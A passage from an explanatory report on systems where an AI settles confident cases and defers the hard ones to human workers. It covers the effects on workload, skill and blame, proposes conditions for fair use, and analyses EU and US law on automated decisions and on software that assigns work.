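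The opposite worry is much older. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) recounts the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating the routine parts of a job leaves people with the most demanding parts. ICMI similarly argues that easy calls gave call-centre staff "cognitive breathing room" between difficult ones.

The Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 call-centre workers in late 2025. As Lee reported in *S. Korea* (2026), 61% said AI had made their working conditions worse. Average daily complaints rose from 8.55 to 10.08 after AI was introduced, and 63% had dealt with complaints related to the AI. The survey was small, came from a union and included some call centres without AI, so these figures are only a rough guide.

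The complaints suggest that an AI's failed attempt can make a case harder for the person who takes it over. A customer who has spent ten minutes with an unhelpful chatbot may be angry by the time a person answers, whereas a photograph is no harder to label after an AI has failed to recognise it. An interview published by the DeGroote School of Business describes the same problem, with more angry callers and more complex calls.

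Content moderation is a harsher example of work in which people receive mostly difficult cases. Moderators review posts that users or AI systems have flagged, and often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one company. The 29% who saw distressing material every day reported more psychological distress and trauma symptoms than the others. Those who saw it weekly or monthly were hardly worse off than those who saw it less often. However, half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

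*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators who worked mainly for international contractors. Their answers suggested that 26% had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48% had depression. Stress and avoidant coping, such as denial or drinking, predicted how severe their symptoms were, but the number of hours a day they spent on distressing material did not. A poor workplace culture was associated with worse depression.

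Questionnaires may exaggerate the rate of illness. In Gauthier and colleagues' smaller American sample, a questionnaire indicated PTSD in five of 19 moderators, but clinical interviews indicated it in only one. Even so, interviewers rated the moderators' symptoms as much more severe than those of 26 data labellers and technical-support workers.

Neither study compared moderators before and after an AI began settling the clear cases, and that change could make their work more or less disturbing. An AI that removed known images of abuse would spare people some of the worst material. One that only approved harmless posts would leave people with less to review, but a larger share of it would be disturbing.

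Working conditions also seem to matter outside moderation. *From Gains to Strains* (2025) surveyed software developers whose employers had adopted AI. Developers with heavier workloads reported more burnout, while those with more autonomy and more time or resources for learning reported less. This doesn't prove that autonomy prevents burnout, but like the studies of moderators, it gives no reason to assume that hard cases are good for people who lack the time and support to handle them.

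### Whether people lose their skills

The best evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths, or polyps, while a doctor examines the bowel. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors in Poland found adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI. In the three months after that, they found adenomas in 22.4% of unassisted examinations. A change in the mix of patients could also explain some of the drop.

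*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline among 13 doctors in Norway. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm before, during and after a period with AI. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. The uncertainty in that comparison allows for a drop of about five percentage points, so some loss of skill is possible. Less experienced doctors found such polyps more often while they had the AI, but showed no clear gain or loss once they worked without it.

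Doctors in both studies still examined every patient themselves. Under inversion they would stop doing the routine examinations, so these results may understate the risk.

### Blame for decisions people don't control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a larger system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's output. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and the nurse misses it, the nurse gets the blame.

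*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 participants, about mistakes by a bank's lending team, such as rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. Participants weren't told which team member had caused the mistake. On a 100-point scale, they gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being the human. The researchers attribute this difference to a belief that an AI has less freedom to act.

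Other research is mixed on whether people blame machines less than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made a mistake, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. What each party did may matter more than whether it was human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second chose to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants put more blame on the hacker, whether that was the person or the AI.

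This suggests that people would hold Ana responsible for mistakes on deferred claims, since she makes the final decision. That is fair if she has enough time and information. It is less fair if the AI sends her 50 illegible forms an hour, and not fair at all if the insurer also holds her responsible for claims that the AI kept and she never saw.

Inversion can also make a good worker look bad. Ana was right on 80% of claims when she handled all 1,000, but she is right on only 75% of the 200 deferred ones. The AI is right on 92.5% of the claims it keeps. Ana's skill hasn't changed, and the AI would have been right on only 55% of the claims it deferred. But an insurer that compared her 75% with her earlier 80% and the AI's 92.5% might conclude that her work had got worse and that the AI should replace her. To judge her fairly, an employer should compare her with other people, or with the AI,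 on the same cases.

### Conditions for acceptable use

Several conditions follow from this. Some of them overlap with legal duties, but there are reasons to adopt them anyway.

| Condition | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Time limits and targets allow for harder cases | Evidence that hard cases take longer |
| People evaluate workers, and compare results on the same cases | Arithmetic, and evidence that workers may not object to harsh AI ratings |
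| Workers regularly see some of the kept cases | Evidence that AI makes confident mistakes; mixed evidence about skill |
| Employers limit daily exposure to distressing cases | Surveys of moderators, with conflicting results |
| Workers can send a case back | Mainly a moral argument |
| Workers know that an AI assigns their cases and have a say in its use | Mainly a moral argument |
| A named person sets the threshold and answers for it | Mainly a moral argument |

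The condition on time has the clearest support. Radiologists in the German breast-screening study typically spent about six times as long on a scan with a warning as on one tagged normal, so a time target based on the old mix of scans would be far too tight for deferred scans. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) proposes that employers explain moderators' targets clearly and let moderators question them.

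Giving people the right to send cases back may not make the team more accurate. The people in the photograph experiment often couldn't tell which hard photographs they would get wrong, and returning a case to an AI that was already unsure would achieve little. The case should go to a colleague or supervisor instead. The moral argument for this right is that nobody should have to take responsibility for a decision they lack the time or information to make.

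Managers appear to rarely consult workers before introducing AI. Only 1.5% of the Korean call-centre workers said that management had done so. Workers know things about their cases that managers may not, so consulting them could improve the system. But they would have a claim to be consulted even if it didn't, because the change affects what they do all day.

A named person should answer for the threshold because choosing it is partly a value judgment. A lower threshold saves wages but leaves more mistakes unnoticed. Guggenberger and colleagues point out that a person must be legally responsible for the process, but that human checks on the results reduce the efficiency gained by letting the AI delegate. Making someone answer for the threshold and its error rate avoids part of this problem, since that person doesn't have to review every case.

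### Decisions that should never start with a machine

Some people would reject inversion for certain decisions even if it met all these conditions. Fügener and colleagues expect their exception for medicine to weaken, since "cultural biases towards human decision makers may not prevail forever". People who object only because machines make mistakes should eventually accept inversion as machines become more accurate.

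But some objections don't depend on accuracy. A defendant facing prison can reasonably expect a hearing from someone who can understand what prison means, respond to what the defendant says and answer for the sentence. An AI that predicted the right sentence more often than judges would still not provide such a hearing. The argument is much weaker for a mammogram, where most women probably care more about whether the cancer is found than about who looks first. Insisting that a human look first could lead to more deaths if inversion turned out to find more cancers.

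Who goes first may also matter less than whether the AI can decide a case against someone without human involvement. An insurer could let the AI pay claims but require a person to decide every claim the AI would refuse. The insurer would still save much of the work, and no customer would lose a claim without a human judgment. The handlers would have to assess each of these claims afresh, though, because if they automatically approved the AI's refusals, the AI would in effect still be making the decision.

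This compromise doesn't work when either answer could do serious harm. Clearing a scan can miss a cancer, and releasing a defendant on bail can endanger someone else. For decisions like these, anyone who thinks a person must be involved before the harm occurs would have to accept the burden of having a person judge every case.

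## What European law requires when software assigns work

An insurer in the European Union may use inversion, but it has different legal duties to its customers and its staff. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when software can decide a customer's claim without human involvement. The AI Act, a 2024 law, regulates some of the software that assigns work to employees.

Suppose the insurer covers privately owned cars. Of every 1,000 claims, its AI settles the 800 it is confident about, paying 680 and refusing 120. It passes the other 200 to Ana and Ben, whose decisions are final.

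### Claims that nobody reads

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The 120 refusals almost certainly count as such decisions. A manager chose the threshold, but no employee has looked at the individual claims, and each refusal denies someone money that the insurer may owe them.

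The 680 payments are automated decisions too, although a customer who receives the full amount has nothing to contest. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act expressly lets insurers automate decisions that give customers what they asked for.

Ana decides the deferred claims that reach her, but a person's formal decision isn't always enough for the law to treat it as human. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks used the scores to decide whether to lend. The question was whether the agency had made a decision or only supplied a score.

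The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it (wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons). One reason, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), was that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, as the German court that referred the case had found. Another was that applicants would otherwise lose their right to meaningful information about how the agency had calculated the score. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the prohibition applies even if the customer never objects.

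SCHUFA involved two organisations, but the same reasoning probably applies when a score passes from software to an employee of the same company:

| What happens to the claim | Solely automated decision? |
|---|---|
| The AI pays it in full | Yes |
| The AI refuses it or pays only part | Yes |
| Ana judges it without seeing the AI's answer | No |
| Ana sees the AI's suggested refusal and nearly always confirms it | Probably, after SCHUFA |

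Hiding the AI's answer on deferred claims therefore has a legal advantage as well as the practical one that the wildlife and hospital experiments suggested. But if Ana took every deferral as a hint of fraud and refused almost all the claims she received, a customer could still argue that the deferral had settled the outcome. If the insurer mixes old claims with known outcomes into her work, it could respond by showing that she approves the valid ones.

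### When the AI may refuse a claim

Article 22 makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the customer, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the customer's explicit consent.

The contract exception is doubtful here, because data-protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly. The insurer already employs people who decide claims, so it would have to explain why they could not decide these 120 as well. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing this test so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The wider package of GDPR changes was still a proposal a year later, when *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) described a trade-union study that concluded the package would weaken workers' data rights.

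Consent must be freely given, so a customer who declines needs a real alternative, such as having Ana handle the claim. The rules are stricter if the AI uses health data, for instance because the driver was injured.

If the insurer relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the refusal. Article 22 doesn't specify how the reviewer should work. But a reviewer who could not change the result, or who always agreed with the AI, would give the customer little protection.

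A right to contest also corrects only mistakes that somebody has a reason to report. In the original insurance example, the AI made 60 mistakes on the 800 claims it kept. If 20 were wrongful refusals and 40 were wrongful payments, reviews could correct at most the 20 refusals, and would correct all 20 only if every wrongly refused customer complained.

Sending all 120 refusals to the handlers would avoid much of the legal difficulty. They would then decide 320 claims, which is 60% more than the 200 under full inversion but 68% fewer than all 1,000. To keep them from simply confirming the AI's refusals, the insurer could mix these claims with the deferred ones and leave both kinds unlabelled.

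The AI Act adds little for this customer. Its strictest rules for permitted AI apply to a list of "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that the insurance entry on the list covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. That entry does not cover settling claims for damaged cars.

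### Which deferral systems count as high-risk for staff

Another entry on the list, on employment, covers AI systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", and systems that monitor or evaluate workers. Whether inversion is covered depends largely on what information the AI has about the person who receives the work.

The draft guidelines exclude systems that rely only on objective, neutral criteria tied to the job, such as availability or a required professional licence. A fixed threshold should therefore fall outside the category, because it needs no information about Ana and a deferred claim can go to whoever is free.

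Learned deferral, by contrast, may use each worker's earlier answers. Under the guidelines, reliability metrics and performance ratings count as personal characteristics. One example in the guidelines is a law firm whose software scores associates on billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness, then uses the score to allocate clients. The Commission classes that system as high-risk because it affects current working conditions and careers.

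The guidelines distinguish a worker's own traits from external factors that prevent them from doing the task, and a predicted accuracy rate is one of the worker's own traits. The insurer could reply that being good at flood claims is more like having a licence than like answering emails promptly, but that argument is weak. A handler who is right 60% of the time can still do the task, unlike one who lacks a required licence.

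| How the system assigns claims | Likely high-risk? |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all claims, then the next free handler | No |
| A threshold, with some claims reserved for licensed staff | No |
| Learned deferral based on other people's pooled answers | Probably not |
| A separate threshold for each handler, based on their accuracy | Yes |
| Learned deferral that predicts each handler's accuracy | Yes |

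The middle row is the least certain. An AI trained on pooled answers, like the one Hemmer and colleagues used, has no information about individual workers. But in a very small team, pooled answers could describe one person. For example, if Ana were the only handler, the staff's average accuracy would be her accuracy.

The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Under the GDPR, profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's performance at work, as learned deferral does when it models Ana.

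The insurer also couldn't avoid these requirements by having a supervisor approve every assignment, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Splitting the software into one module that predicts Ana's accuracy and another that hands out the claims wouldn't help either, because the two would count as a single system under the guidelines.

A plain threshold can also become high-risk because of what the insurer adds to it. An AI system that rates Ana on the deferred claims would count as evaluating her performance, even if the ratings didn't affect her pay. So might one that marked her down for sending claims back. But the guidelines make an exception for software that supports workers without putting pressure on them and reports only to them. Under this exception, an insurer could show Ana which of her decisions had been wrong without showing her record to her manager.

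This distinction protects workers, but it could also make decisions less accurate. In the earlier example with Cara, learned deferral got 50 more claims right than the plain threshold. The Act would regulate learned deferral more heavily because it uses information about her, so an insurer that wanted to avoid the paperwork might choose the plain threshold.

All of this rests on draft guidelines. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The guidelines "are not binding", as the European Commission (2026) notes in their introduction, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

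### Duties towards staff, and when they begin

If the system is high-risk, the insurer must tell Ana, Ben and any workers' representatives about it before using it at work. The insurer must also appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system.

Article 14 requires the system's design to let these people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also let them stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much. The article doesn't require someone to approve every assignment.

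Ana can't provide this oversight just by deciding deferred claims, since she may have no power to change which ones reach her. The insurer would need someone else, such as a claims manager, who could notice that the software was sending Ben all the flood claims and intervene.

These rules for employment systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline from the European Parliament's research service. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them because technical standards and national supervision were running late. Even after they take effect, they generally won't cover a private company's existing system until its design changes significantly.

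Whatever the level of risk, companies must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they work with. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, which had required companies to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. Training handlers in what a deferral means, as Jabbour and colleagues suggested for clinicians, would be a sensible way to meet the current duty.

The GDPR also protects Ana, because her accuracy record is personal data. She can ask the insurer what it holds about her and how it uses that information. Article 22 is less likely to help her, because receiving one claim instead of another hardly affects someone on a fixed salary. It could matter to someone paid per job.

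### Handlers who work through an app

Suppose the insurer sent its deferred claims to freelancers through an app instead of employing Ana and Ben. The company running the app would probably be a digital labour platform under the Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive gives these workers stronger rights over automated assignment than the AI Act gives employees, and those rights apply whether or not the software models their behaviour.

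The platform must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions on workers at least every two years, with their representatives involved. It must have enough trained staff to do this, with the authority to override the software. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

Workers can ask for an explanation of decisions that the software made or supported, and can request a review. The platform must answer within two weeks. A freelancer who suddenly stopped receiving deferred claims could therefore ask why, but the directive gives Ana no comparable right.

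In most of the EU, however, these rights don't yet exist in practice. Only four countries met the deadline to implement them (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by the day before the deadline (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

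Newpost's *Εργασία στις πλατφόρμες* (2026) reported on 1 December that Greece's government had presented a bill requiring human control of critical decisions. Poland was still working on a draft. The Commission can take late countries to court, but until their parliaments act, freelancers in those countries generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, because directives bind governments.

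### Plans to cover every workplace

Most people who get their work assignments from software are ordinary employees. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) report that 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies surveyed in October 2026 used AI or algorithmic management. They argue that existing law leaves gaps. An employer can comply with data-protection rules and still set unreasonable targets, and the AI Act doesn't cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI.

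In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces. It wanted people, not software, to make decisions such as hiring, dismissal and changes to pay. The Commission has taken up the subject in its planned Quality Jobs Act. In July 2026, it made algorithmic management one of five priority areas in a consultation with employers and unions. That month, Pape (2026) cautioned in *Towards a quality jobs act* that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five areas.

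A draft that has since leaked would ban algorithms from firing workers and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm, according to Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (9 December 2026). A ban on automated dismissal wouldn't affect an AI that only chooses which claims Ana sees. The right to request reviews could matter more, for example if deferred claims left her too little time for each one. But the Commission's proposal could still change, and Parliament and the national governments would then have to agree on it.

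### The United States

The US has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. California nearly regulated automated management with Senate Bill 7, which its supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have required employers to notify workers about software used in employment decisions, including the assignment of work, and barred employers from relying solely on such software to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that the notice requirements were too broad and pointing to rules from the state's privacy agency. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced another version in 2026.

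From January 2027, the privacy agency's rules require many businesses to give notice when software replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including how work is allocated. But employers don't have to let workers opt out of software that only allocates work or sets pay, provided it works as intended and doesn't discriminate.

California has a rule for customers that is close to the compromise in which people decide every refusal. Since 2025, only a doctor or another qualified professional, not an AI, may deny health cover on the grounds that a treatment is medically unnecessary. The law doesn't cover damaged cars, but it shows that a legislature can set different rules for approvals and refusals instead of regulating the whole system.

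### Who may set the threshold

None of the three European laws specifies who may choose the threshold or how many mistakes it may let through. The GDPR makes the insurer responsible for automated decisions about its customers, whether a director, a data scientist or an outside supplier chose the threshold. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. It also requires the insurer to follow the supplier's instructions for these systems, which might limit its choice of threshold. The Act imposes neither requirement on a car insurer that uses a plain threshold.

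National labour law may give staff some influence. In Germany, for example, employers need the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' performance, and software that logs every decision Ana makes could qualify. That would give her representatives a say in how the insurer uses the logs, but not necessarily in how many claims the AI keeps.

Customers have even less influence. The insurer could move the threshold without asking them, which would change how many of them get a human decision.
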